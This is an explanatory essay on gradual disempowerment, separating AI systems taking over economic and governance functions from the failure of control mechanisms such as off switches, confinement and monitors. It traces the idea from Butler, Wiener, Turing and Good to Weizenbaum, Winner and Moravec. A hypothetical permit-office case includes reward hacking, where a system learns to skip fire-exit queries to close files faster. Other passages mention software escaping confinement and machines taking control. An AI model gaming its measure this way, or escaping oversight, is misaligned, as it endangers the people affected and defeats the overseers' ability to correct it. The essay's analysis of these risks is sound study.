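# Gradual disempowerment: AI systems taking over economic and governance functions

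## Two concerns about machines smarter than people

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) systems replace people in many separate steps, without any seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It is part of a wider body of thought about what could go wrong if machines come to outperform people at most intellectual work. One concern is who would end up running a society's companies and public offices, and another is whether engineers can keep a particular machine under control. Authors often treat the two together, and it is not obvious whether they should.

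The concern about functions is that AI systems will take over the ongoing work of running an economy and a government, such as allocating capital, hiring, taxing, policing and drafting law. This could happen without anyone intending the overall result and without any machine misbehaving. A bank might automate lending because software does it better than its loan officers, and a ministry might automate benefit decisions because it is short of staff. After enough such choices, the people who nominally hold these jobs could no longer affect the decisions.

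The concern about mechanisms is that the devices and methods meant to keep an AI system's behaviour acceptable may fail. These technical safety mechanisms include off switches, confinement to an isolated network, a specified goal, training and monitoring. Software can escape its confinement, a goal can reward the wrong thing, and a monitor can miss what it should catch. The consequences range from a chatbot offering an unauthorised discount to a catastrophe caused by a far more capable system.

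Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the same distinction in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They separate losing control of AI systems from losing the ability to influence the world in desired ways, and object that writers often imply the first leads to the second without making clear how. They define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition concerns people and institutions, so one can ask whether they are in control without first asking what any machine is doing.

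### A permit office

Building permits are one example of government work that cities are already partly handing to AI. In March 2026, Denver's council voted 10–1 for a five-year, $4.6 million contract for CivCheck, a tool that checks applications against the city's requirements before staff see them. About 37% of applications get through on the first submission, and the permitting office wants 80% (Colorado Politics, *Denver approves $4.6M AI-powered permit review contract*, 2026). Staff still do the final review, but the planning department went from 310 budgeted positions in 2025 to 251 in 2026 (Colorado Politics, *Denver considers AI-powered permitting contract*, 2026). Those cuts followed a budget deficit and came before the council approved the tool, so they aren't evidence that AI displaced anyone, but they show the kind of pressure an office is under when it decides how much work to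 hand over.

Some years later, a city might use a system that reads every application and recommends approval, refusal or changes. The safety mechanism has two parts: training meant to make the system apply the building code as the planning director intends, and an off switch that sends every open file back to staff.

Giving the system this work is delegation, which means handing a decision or function to an AI system, whether or not anybody can in practice take it back. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that delegation necessarily assigns authority and responsibility, and so raises the question of who answers for the outcome. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) adds that people who give an AI agent loosely worded instructions also hand over much of the say in how the task gets done. For example, a director who asks for the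 backlog to be cleared safely lets the software decide which clauses deserve close reading and when an architect must redraw a plan.

Some definitions of delegation require that it be revocable. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with people who let software act through their online accounts, defines a delegation right as revocable and limited in scope, and warns that without revocation the arrangement begins to resemble a transfer of the account. For a public office, it is better not to make revocability part of the definition, because a city may have a contractual right to cancel at any time and still be unable to do so if nobody is left who can read a structural drawing.

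A system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what the person or body it works for wants. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this on the podcast AXRP (2021) as an AI "trying to do what you want it to do". Because the definition only requires trying, an intent-aligned permit system can still misread the fire code, just as a diligent new clerk can. A system is also intent-aligned with a particular person or body, so one that is aligned with the planning director may be indifferent to the applicant, the tenants next door or the council.

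### Four cases

It is harder to tell whether officials have kept the function than whether the mechanism works, because the signature on a permit looks the same either way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost effective influence and permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. It notes that they could still hold formal authority after both losses. Applied to one office, the test is whether officials can judge a recommendation on its merits, overrule it, and take the work back within a tolerable time. If they cannot, they have ceded the function, even if they keep formal authority.

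| | The mechanism works | The mechanism fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials keep the function** | The system gives sound advice; staff check it and decide | The system passes unsafe plans; staff notice, switch it off and carry on by hand |
| **Officials have ceded the function** | The system applies the code faithfully and decides everything; no official could resume the work | The system passes unsafe plans; no official can tell, or do the work instead |

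By their own account, today's permit offices are in the top left. Sequeira reports in *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* that CivCheck cut the average number of review cycles for one- and two-family homes in Honolulu from 3.4 to 1.4, according to the city. The director of the permitting department says that the tool cannot decide less clear-cut cases, such as an unusual site or an effect on the neighbourhood, and planners still decide those. They could probably take back the rest, since they did all of it themselves until recently.

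Suppose the training goes wrong while the staff are still there. The city scored its system on how fast it closes files, so the system learned not to raise queries about the width of fire exits, which slow files down. (Researchers call this reward hacking: a system scores well on the stated measure in a way that defeats its purpose.) A reviewer who still checks drawings finds two narrow staircases in one week, the director switches the system off, and the office spends a month rechecking old approvals. Milder failures are routine. In Seattle's pilot, Sequeira reports, CivCheck was accurate on 87% of completeness checks, which leaves about one in eight for a person to catch. Even when the city keeps its reviewers, a failure can do harm, because people may have moved into the building before anyone notices. Reviewers also protect only against bad permits. Their skill with drawings would not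 help if a much more capable system broke into the city's network.

The bottom-left case is why people doubt that the two concerns are the same. The training worked as intended. The system applies the building code exactly as the council wrote it, builders like the system, and the buildings are sound. Over fifteen years the reviewers retired, and the city reasonably chose not to replace them. One official remains and signs a batch of permits every morning. The code has grown so long that only software can keep it consistent, and the council asks the same system to draft amendments and explain the current rules. The off switch also works, but the director will not use it because construction in the city would stop.

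No machine in that office has disobeyed anyone. Tomašev and colleagues call the human side of this de-skilling. People lose practice, then the ability to do the task or judge it accurately, until they can delegate the task but can't assess the result. They also warn that an organisation may keep an official in the chain merely to absorb liability. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its problem profile *Gradual disempowerment*, imagines government officials who find that they don't understand the systems running key services well enough to change them successfully.

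If the system really is compliant, the director can order it to train new reviewers, so it seems she has not lost control. But someone has to notice the need, give the order and find the money, year after year, for skills that the city never seems to use. She would also be relying on the system's own account of whether the new reviewers were any good. How well this would work therefore depends on budgets and rivals as well as on software.

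An office can hand over its decisions to an AI system without deciding to. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only give advice becomes an actor as fast as its user stops second-guessing it, and that the system's own outputs drive how fast this happens. A reviewer who has agreed with five hundred sound recommendations will read the next one quickly. So a check at launch showing that no single answer could do much harm will become outdated as users scrutinize the answers less. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the same process in whole governments. Institutions come to treat human deliberation as a bottleneck, delegate more, and let human capacity decline, until people can no longer contest decisions even though they can still vote. The paper is about an imagined world around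 2049, so it proposes this mechanism rather than documenting it.

When an AI system fails in an office that has handed its work over to that system, the failure and the office's dependence on AI make each other worse. For example, the system might approve building plans with fire exits that are too narrow, and the one remaining official signs them. The city discovers the fault through a fire, and then needs another AI system to find out what the old one was doing.

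Two complications apply to the whole grid. First, control exists at different levels, as Chin and colleagues stress, and people can lose it at one level while keeping it at another. A city that has handed its permit office over to AI can hire reviewers from the next county, and its voters still choose the council. Losing one such office is a nuisance, but the concern about functions becomes serious when the next county, the courts and the tax authority have also handed over control. Second, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Denver receives close to 1,000 applications a month. If applicants' own AI tools sent in twenty times as many, reviewers would lose control over what gets built in the city even if they had delegated nothing.

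### What people lose

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions roughly in line with their interests. People exert explicit influence on purpose, as when residents elect the council, speak at a hearing on a proposed tower, appeal against a refusal or take their business to another city. They have implicit influence because institutions cannot work without their labour, taxes or cooperation. A mayor who wants an unsafe building approved for a friend needs a reviewer to sign it, and the reviewer may refuse or call a newspaper. The city also depends on its reviewers' work, so it has to keep them reasonably content and has a reason to listen when they complain, as they did in Honolulu after the launch of a new cloud platform for permits. More than 150 employees, half the staff, answered an anonymous survey, and their responses were almost universally negative;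 many wanted the old system back.

Replacing the reviewers directly removes implicit influence, while explicit influence formally remains. Explicit influence may weaken too, if residents at a hearing can no longer find anyone who understands the decision they are complaining about. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit influence may well be the more important of the two, and that people underrate it because they have never seen it absent. Its importance is hard to measure for the same reason.

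The losses also differ in depth. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence but may remain well off. Residents of the city with the faithful system get their permits in two days and live in good houses, but have almost no say in what the city becomes. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. The permit office would approve data centres and power lines because their owners pay the most for scarce land and energy. Families could not get or afford a site for a house, and could not follow the rules without an AI system to interpret them. Someone could think relative disempowerment likely and absolute disempowerment far-fetched, because evidence that people will be prosperous without influence does not show that they will become destitute.

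### How the two concerns might be related

The two concerns may be one problem. On this view, if the director of the faithful-system office has lost something that she minds losing, then the system never fully did what she wanted, and the engineers defined their safety mechanism too narrowly. 80,000 Hours finds it hard to separate gradual disempowerment from the risk of AI systems that seek power for themselves. The view would gain support if every detailed account of people ceding functions to AI turned out to contain a system acting against the wishes of those it serves, and if one remedy removed both problems. A case in which each system gave its principal what they wanted, and people still lost influence, would count against it.

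Comparing the two concerns is informative only if a mechanism counts as working when it meets the standard its makers set beforehand. If "what the principal wanted" instead includes everything that any citizen would want on reflection, the two concerns become the same by definition.

Alternatively, the problems are distinct but solving one solves the other. Solving the problem of mechanisms could solve the problem of functions. 80,000 Hours records the view that if people avoid the other risks from AI, advanced systems will help them through this one. In the permit office, the software would flag that reviewers were losing their skill and would send them some files for practice, a measure that Tomašev and colleagues tentatively suggest. Supporting this view requires showing that officials would act on good advice, as well as receive it, even when acting costs money and a neighbouring city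 that ignores the advice issues permits faster. Solving the problem of functions could also solve the problem of mechanisms, if officials who stay competent can contain whatever goes wrong with the software. Records of failures that staff caught in time would support this, while a failure that did its damage before any office could respond, or outside the reach of every office, would be evidence against it.

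Alternatively, each problem can occur without the other. Showing this requires two cases, one in which people lose their functions while the mechanisms work, and one in which a mechanism fails while people keep their functions. If only one case were shown, solving one problem might still solve the other. Kulveit and colleagues claim that the first case is possible, writing that societal systems can drift from human interests even while each AI system follows the local specification of its goals. They argue from incentives, since no society has yet gone through this.

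A single coherent case is enough to show that one concern can arise without the other. It does not show how often this would happen, or how much solving one problem would reduce the other. Answering those questions requires measuring how strongly the two problems are related, for instance by studying whether offices with more reliable systems keep more or fewer people who could do the work themselves, and whether serious failures cluster where nobody can check the software any longer.

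## 1863 to 1965: Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good

The concern that machines will take over human functions is older than the computer. In June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Its author, Samuel Butler, was a young Englishman who ran a remote sheep farm and had read Darwin. He traced machines from the lever, the wedge and the pulley up to the steam engine, as a naturalist might trace a family of animals. He asked which creature would follow people as the dominant one on earth, and answered that people were building it themselves. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea, at least three authors wrote at length in the twenty years after 1860 about machines that reproduce and evolve.

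### Butler's argument from dependence

Butler's argument assumes very little about what machines can do. People improve machines every year, while human bodies and minds hardly change. People adopt each improvement because it benefits them. More and more of them then spend their working lives feeding, repairing and designing machines, until they cannot stop. Butler ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if readers thought this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

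Butler enlarged the letter in 1865 and later worked it into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a traveller who finds a country that has outlawed machinery. Three chapters reproduce the treatise that persuaded the Erewhonians to ban it. The treatise's fictional author admits that they can't destroy every machine, because people with no tools, and no knowledge of how to make them, would die out within six weeks. He wants to destroy the machines people can still do without, before they come to depend on more of them. After arguing over the cut-off, the Erewhonians destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years.

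The treatise also explains why nobody would resist. The change would be too gradual to offend anyone's sense of what they were due. Bondage would come "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches", and the desires of people and machines would never clash badly enough to cause a fight. This passage shows that Butler was concerned only about machines taking over functions. Boilers burst in the 1860s, and engineers fitted safety valves to prevent it, but his argument would be just as strong if every valve had worked.

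Butler thought that people might live well under this regime. In the letter, they end up like horses and dogs with a kind owner. In the novel, the machines rule "with a rod of iron" but treat people kindly because they need servants to feed and mend them. Human happiness is safe as long as people are profitable to the machines. This is relative disempowerment in which a form of implicit influence protects people. Butler assumed that machines would always need people to reproduce. If machines could build and repair one another, he would have no reason to expect kindness.

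Butler was writing satire, and in a later preface he called the machine chapters a specious misuse of analogy. The argument is weakest where it moves from people's dependence on machines to rule by machines. People have depended on wheat for thousands of years without being governed by it. In 1872 a mill hand tended a loom because a mill owner paid him to, and the owner chose which looms to buy. Butler saw this difficulty, and the novel includes a rival theory based on his second article in the *Press*, which he said treated machines "from a different point of view". On this theory machines are extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies, and the rich have the most of them. Machinery would then shift power from some people to others, rather than to the machines. The conclusion that machines will rule follows more easily if they also make decisions, which no machine of Butler's time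 could do.

### Dubarle's governing machine and Wiener's answer

On 28 December 1948 the French newspaper *Le Monde* published a review of *Cybernetics*, a new book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had coined the word for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The reviewer, Dominique Dubarle, was a Dominican friar who, according to Futuribles, had trained in mathematical logic. In the review he imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, calls it a dystopia from the birth of computing.

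Dubarle's machine would collect data on production, markets and opinion, combine them with what is known of average human psychology, calculate how a situation would probably develop, and use that forecast to find the most favourable decision. He pointed out that gunners already had machines to predict the path of an aircraft, and that a chess-playing machine was possible in principle. Moatti (2017), in *Vocabulaire et controverses autour de la cybernétique et du transhumain, années 1960-1970*, highlights the importance Dubarle gave to probability. Nobody can determine human affairs exactly, so the machine would have to work with probabilities.

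Dubarle then drew on game theory, which the mathematician John von Neumann had developed. If politics and trade are games with many players, a state with such a machine is the best-informed player in each. The state could offer everyone else a choice between planned cooperation and immediate ruin, and it would never need to use violence. Citizens could still refuse, but they would be worse off if they did.

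He doubted that this would happen soon, because the rules of human games change as people react to the results, and pollsters had just failed to predict the American presidential election of 1948. He saw only two ways to make people predictable enough. Either most people stay ignorant while a skilled player exploits them, or they have enough goodwill to leave their decisions to a privileged few. He feared a world state that would keep the masses statistically happy and be worse than hell for anyone who saw clearly. Yet he also wrote, in the English version printed in Tiqqun's *The Cybernetic Hypothesis*, that the machine might replace ordinary politics "for better or worse, who knows?"

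Dubarle, too, worried about a machine taking over functions of government without supposing that it would disobey the state or pursue a goal nobody had given it. A more reliable machine would not have reassured him. If anything, the danger he described grows as the machine improves, because a state that predicts badly cannot corner its citizens.

Wiener, in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), quoted the review at length and answered it. He thought the governing machine was far too crude to take control of humanity on its own. The real danger, he wrote, was that a person or a small group might use such machines, though helpless by themselves, to increase their control over everyone else. He added that political leaders might also manage populations without machines, using techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them.

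So in 1950 Wiener thought that other people would hold the power. In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, the machines' owners may lose influence along with everyone else, and in Butler the machines themselves become dominant. Wiener thought people were safe for the moment because a machine could not yet take in the huge range of what human beings may do. Dubarle had made much the same point about changing rules. This is a limit of the technology, so it no longer protects people once machines get better at prediction.

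In the same chapter, Wiener also warned that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will be "completely literal-minded", and that people should not let it decide their conduct until they have examined the principles it acts on. He considered a machine that can learn no safer, because it need not decide as people would have. He compared a learning machine to the genie in the *Arabian Nights*, and retold W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes on the paw for £200 and receives it from a company official as compensation for his son's death in the factory's machinery.

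For Wiener, both concerns arise when people delegate decisions. He argued that someone who passes a decision to a machine remains responsible for it, whether or not the machine can learn, and will face that responsibility again in a worse form. He said the same of machines "of flesh and blood", by which he meant bureaus, armies, laboratories and corporations. When an organisation uses people as cogs, it makes little difference that they are alive. On this view, a ministry with a badly chosen target and a computer with a badly chosen goal have the same fault. This partly connects the two concerns, but the danger Wiener called the real one doesn't depend on that fault, because a ruling group could choose its machines' goals carefully and get exactly what it wanted.

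In the same book, Wiener also expected "an abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour. He called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour, and concluded that workers who competed with it would have to accept the conditions of slaves. In a later book, he wrote that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural". He said much more about the hardship of losing work than about what workers lose politically when their labour is no longer needed.

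### Turing's two broadcasts

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked out much of the theory behind the computer, gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* for The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme produced in Manchester. He assumed for the sake of argument that people could build thinking machines. Once the machines had started thinking, he said, it would not take them long "to outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as Butler describes in *Erewhon*.

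Later writers often quote Turing's prediction without its last clause, which refers to *Erewhon*. The timeline by Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, stops at the words "take control" and lists the remark under a rapid transition to machine takeover. In *Erewhon*, however, the machines win slowly and without a struggle. Turing's reasoning differs somewhat from Butler's, since he expected machines to rule because they think better than people, not because people need them. He didn't say whether they would do it by force, by giving good advice or by becoming indispensable, and the passage doesn't mention any safety device.

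In his other talk of that year, "Can Digital Computers Think?", Turing said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said they should as a species "feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He called this a danger that could reasonably cause anxiety, and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

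This sentence separates the two concerns, because Turing supposes that the off switch works and says that people would have lost something anyway. The only loss he names is pride. A humbled species could still run its own courts and set its own taxes, so he is not describing a case like the permit office, where the switch works but the officials have ceded their function.

Scholars disagree about how seriously to take Turing's forecast. On one reading he is being ironic, mocking intellectuals who are relaxed about machines until their own jobs are threatened. The text gives this reading some support. Just before the line about control, Turing says that intellectuals would fear for their work but would probably be mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines. If he was being ironic, the forecast is weaker evidence of what he believed, but it still relies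 on *Erewhon* and still describes people giving up their place without a fight.

Turing didn't say whether the switch in his second talk would prevent the outcome in his first. It would do so only if people could tell which moments were strategic and could manage without power at those moments. Butler had already argued that they could not manage without it, and nine years after Turing's broadcasts, Wiener argued that they would not be able to tell which moments were strategic.

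### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* on 6 May 1960, begins with Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener rejected what he described as a common reason for dismissing it, the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put in. If that were true, people could interfere with a machine at any time and change what it was doing. But machines, he wrote, "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and this makes them both effective and dangerous.

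Wiener's main example was a checkers program that IBM had developed. The simplest kind of game-playing machine gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and picks the move with the highest total. An opponent soon learns its habits. The IBM program also reviewed past games from time to time and worked out which weights would have matched the games that were won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it, though Wiener noted that it was still clumsy in the endgame. Nobody had given it the weights it ended up with, and Wiener took that to mean that its maker no longer had completely effective control of it.

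From there Wiener raised two separate difficulties, though he did not clearly distinguish them. The first is speed. People may in principle be able to understand anything a machine does, but perhaps only long after it has acted, when their criticism is useless, like a driver who reacts only after hitting the wall. Wiener compared the problem of using an off switch to ataxia, a loss of coordination. Patients may have sound muscles but fall over because they cannot sense where their limbs are. Similarly, the operators of a very fast machine may have a working switch and still "not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

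The other difficulty is giving the machine the right purpose. A factory owner who programs a bottle plant for maximum output may go bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. If a general staff trains a machine on a war game whose rules for victory don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points but destroy the country. Wiener concluded that when people start a machine whose actions are too fast and irrevocable for them to interfere, they had better be sure that it has "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

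The bottle factory's owner goes bankrupt because the factory has the wrong goal and people react too slowly to correct it. Either problem alone would do less harm. The example also shows that a faulty goal can ruin a person without any wider loss of control, because other firms would go on making bottles and the bankrupt owner could still vote.

Wiener returned to Butler when discussing slavery, which he thought contradictory as well as cruel. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but the two are not fully compatible. He supposed that many a clever Greek philosopher enslaved to a duller Roman must have "dominated the actions of his master rather than obeyed his wishes". He added that Butler's catastrophe of machine dominance comes nearer as machines become more capable. Here Wiener connects the two concerns most firmly, since machine dominance comes about because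 people lose control over particular machines.

Joining them this way changed Butler's argument. In *Erewhon*, people become subordinate to machines because the machines do what people want, whereas in the *Science* article the machines do something people don't want, too fast for anyone to stop them. The article also leaves out the small group of rulers whom Wiener saw as the real danger in 1950. A reader who knew Butler only through this article could reasonably conclude that better goals and quicker monitoring would remove the threat, though neither would have helped the Erewhonians.

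The article's last section fits Butler better. Wiener said trouble arises wherever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. His example of a slow process was scientific research, for which fifty years are like a day in a person's life. A scientist sees only a small part of it, so he can only partly judge whether it still serves the ends he cares about. Wiener did not apply this reasoning to automation, but it would also apply to an office that loses its skilled staff over a generation, since no single official is there long enough to watch it happen.

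On 16 September 1960, *Science* printed a reply to Wiener by Arthur Samuel, who worked at IBM and had written the checkers program. Samuel called his reply a refutation and defended the belief that Wiener had attacked. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote in the passage that Today in Science History reproduces. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that somebody has not put in. Its apparent intentions are those of the programmer, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Samuel accepted that people should take care to give a machine the purpose they want. Somebody who wants a warm house in the morning should set the thermostat correctly, but can then go to sleep without worrying that the furnace will change its mind.

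Samuel's reply works against the comparison with an enslaved philosopher, because the philosopher has a will of his own. It works much less well against the bottle factory, which follows its owner's instruction exactly and makes every bottle from what he put in. Trouble can start with the subsidiary intentions Samuel mentions, when a program given a simple aim derives a step that its author would have forbidden had he thought of it. A thermostat has almost no room for this, but a program that rewrites its own weights, as Samuel's did in learning to beat him, has a good deal more.

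Samuel was arguing only about the mechanism, and did not dispute that people should hand work over to machines. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field no threat to man and spoke of problems that "should, in all justice, be delegated to machines". If machines are wholly subservient, delegating to them leaves control with the programmers, whose intentions govern all the output. But programmers are few, and the people whose lives the decisions affect may have no control over them. Dubarle's state, for example, would easily meet Samuel's condition that machines only carry out their programmers' intentions.

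Much later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised an earlier paper of Wiener's on automatic machinery as level-headed, in contrast to the one in *Science*. He approved of its view that computers do no great harm, which Wiener had made conditional on "the primacy of man over his means of production". Samuel seems to have taken this condition for granted, but someone worried about AI taking over economic and governance functions would doubt it.

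### Good's docile machine

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, predicted in a 1959 paper that a good enough machine could design a better one. People would then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. He thought that whether this led to utopia or extermination would depend on the machines, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

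Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, took this further into government. He thought that machines that were "properly 'motivated'" could make useful political and economic suggestions, and that they would have to do so to make up for problems they had caused. They would cause overpopulation, by eliminating disease, and unemployment, by designing efficient robots. The robots would take their orders from people, although their "brains" would probably be in the main machines. He wanted there eventually to be only one such oracle, controlled by the United Nations, so that rival machines would not come into conflict.

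The essay is partly a joke, and its jokes resemble Dubarle's ideas. Good suggests that people would accept the machines' advice if it was sensible and came in impressive, "status-acquiring boxes". If America and Russia each built a machine, the two would meet at a summit conference, presumably by satellite, and decide to merge into one, which he calls a possible route to world government. The two governments in this story lose their sovereignty because their machine advisers agree with each other, although no machine disobeys or deceives anyone. Good put the date at 1978 and thought the result would be well worth the price. He mentions functions passing to machines throughout the essay, but presents this as a benefit with some side effects, which the machines would also deal with.

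Good's best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom later took up the idea, as Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* recounts. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

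People who quote Good sometimes leave out the proviso. The collection of his sayings at organism.earth ends the sentence at the last invention, which makes a conditional claim look unconditional. The proviso makes the paper's concern about mechanisms plain. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* prints the whole passage and his next remark, that it was curious how seldom anyone made this point outside science fiction. Wiener had made a very similar point in *Science* five years earlier.

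Good's condition is odd because it relies on the machine to tell engineers how to control it, so they delegate even the work of control. They would have to trust the machine before they had the means to check it, and it would be far cleverer than anyone judging its advice. His reasoning could still hold if docility is easy to get at first but hard to keep, since people could then ask for instructions while the machine would still give honest ones. Good did not explain why docility would be easier to get than to keep.

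Even a docile machine could take over people's functions. Once people no longer needed to invent anything, they would not be needed in science, and by Good's 1959 account they would have no necessary work either. He treated this as good news. In the excerpts organism.earth collects from the conclusion of his 1965 paper, he expected an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and said only that it would "transform society in an unimaginable way".

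## 1970 to 2000: Dependence on computers and the automated economy

In 1960, Wiener's main example of a machine that had surpassed its maker was a program that played checkers. By the early 1970s, governments and armies were using software to help make policy. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, thought Wiener's warning had come true for these institutions.

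### Weizenbaum's programs without authors

Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, distinguishes programs based on a theory from programs that their makers merely got working. Mathlab, which did applied mathematics, was based on a theory, so a user who thought its answer was wrong was, program errors aside, disagreeing with the mathematics. Many of the programs that managers, officials and generals relied on had no such theory. Teams had patched them together over years, and most of the programmers had left by the time anyone used them. His examples were the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the war games in the Pentagon.

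He thought that, as a result, decisions come to depend on rules that nobody knows explicitly and nobody can change, because a substantial change to a system that nobody understands will probably break it. The operating systems of some large computers were already like this. Nobody liked them, but too many people depended on them to get rid of them.

Weizenbaum worried less about bad operating systems, which are only a nuisance, than about policymakers who used computer systems and believed they were still making policy when no human being was responsible any longer for what the machine produced. His father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree, whereas the Pentagon's systems had, in effect, no author.

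In the permit office, the last remaining official signs every recommendation, but the system at least applies the code faithfully. Nobody could say that of Weizenbaum's systems, because nobody knew what rules they followed. His examples therefore suggest that people can lose a function without being able to tell whether the software works, rather than showing them losing it while the software works.

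Weizenbaum named these systems but described none of them in detail, and he conceded that computers had so far changed society much less than the press claimed. The phrase "cannot be changed" is also too strong, because organisations do replace old software, though often late and at great expense.

He also worried about ordinary malfunctions. On 11 September 1971 a programming error destroyed 117 weather balloons at once, and he feared that a similar error could launch nuclear missiles. But he objected to letting engineers frame the problem. When people feel threatened by large data banks, he argued, an engineer asks what "electronic wizardry" would make the data banks safe, and nobody asks whether they are needed.

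In a passage from *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that Nicholas Carr quotes on Edge, Joseph Weizenbaum writes that a computer becomes indispensable once it is so enmeshed in a structure that removing it would fatally damage the whole. He called this virtually a tautology. It is still useful because it explains dependence by how an organisation has arranged itself around a machine, so even a simple payroll program could become indispensable.

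According to a summary by the SSRC, an American social science council, Weizenbaum accepted that AI might be possible but still held that people should never let computers make important decisions. He distinguished deciding, a calculation that somebody could eventually program, from choosing, which takes judgment. In one of his stories, retold in lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam did not feel that a moral objection was enough, so they proposed laying landmines on a large scale instead, replacing the question of whether to do something with the question of how to do it.

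There are two ways to defend his rule about important decisions. One is that computers lack compassion and wisdom and would therefore choose badly. A machine whose judgments were as humane as a good judge's would weaken this defense. The other draws on his complaint about vanished responsibility, and holds that somebody must be answerable for a prison sentence and a program can't be. This defense applies however well the machine decides, but if the machine is better, some people will get worse verdicts or worse medical treatment so that a human being can be answerable for the decision.

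### Winner on drift

Weizenbaum believed that individual scientists could refuse to build harmful systems, and he called it thoroughly immoral to reason that "if I don't do it, someone else will". The political scientist Langdon Winner was more interested in why refusal is so rare. His *Autonomous Technology* (1977) starts from the standard picture of democratic politics, in which people notice a threat to their interests, organise and bargain. New technology disrupts the first step, because people often don't learn that their interests are at stake until the effects have taken hold, and by then they can only ask for compensation. Winner called this "barndoor closure".

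Other political scientists proposed doing more research into the effects of technology and helping the people affected to organise sooner. Winner doubted that this would be enough, because ignorance was only part of the cause. Some effects are unforeseeable, but anyone could have predicted that cities would get noisier, and nobody limited the noise before it harmed people's health. He described such consequences as "not not intended", meaning that the original plan seldom contained anything to prevent them. Industrial societies expect inventions to have effects their inventors did not plan, and they put up with the harms because they count on the benefits.

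Computers were one of Winner's examples. The people who make them more powerful seldom study the whole range of their uses, and the people who run a particular application know little about its social effects. Winner called the result a "voluntary determinism", because people could direct the technology but have agreed not to ask too early where it is taking them.

He also described what he called reverse adaptation, which Mars Hill Audio summarises as people adjusting their ends to fit the technical means they have. For example, a city's residents might start out wanting safe and pleasant streets but, after years of automated permits, come to want whatever the software can score. They could still vote, but they would vote for what the system already provides.

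Winner's account applies to pesticides and traffic as well as computers, so it can't by itself show which technologies take decisions away from people. But it does explain why people would fail to object even to effects they could see coming, which Butler's story leaves out. One remedy Winner explored, "epistemological luddism", was to unplug or dismantle a system to learn how people depend on it. A permit office could try this by working without its software for one week a year.

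### Moravec's companies without people

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, looked forward to much of what Weizenbaum and Winner feared. His books *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) predict that robots will overtake people. His essay *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) works out what the economy would look like. He expected robots with general human competence between 2030 and 2040.

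He argues that robots would displace so much labour that the working day would have to shrink to almost nothing to keep everyone employed. People could sell services to one another, but service workers get part of their income from customers who work in farming and manufacturing. If robots did that work, the money would stay in those industries, because robots don't buy services. At the extreme, warehouses would fill with essential goods that nobody could afford.

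Ownership prevents the extreme case. A company can replace a worker with something more efficient, but its owners stay until they sell. Shareholders would go on collecting dividends and spending them, and everyone else would live by serving shareholders, much as townspeople once served a landed gentry. Moravec thought that a majority with the vote would refuse to live like this. He mentions a proposal by James Albus, who headed the automation division of America's National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen stock in trusts that own automated industries. Moravec himself suggested using social security. The government would tax the robot companies, pay out the money as pensions, and gradually lower the retirement age towards birth. (The economist Robin Hanson put the effect of such machines on wages into formal models.)

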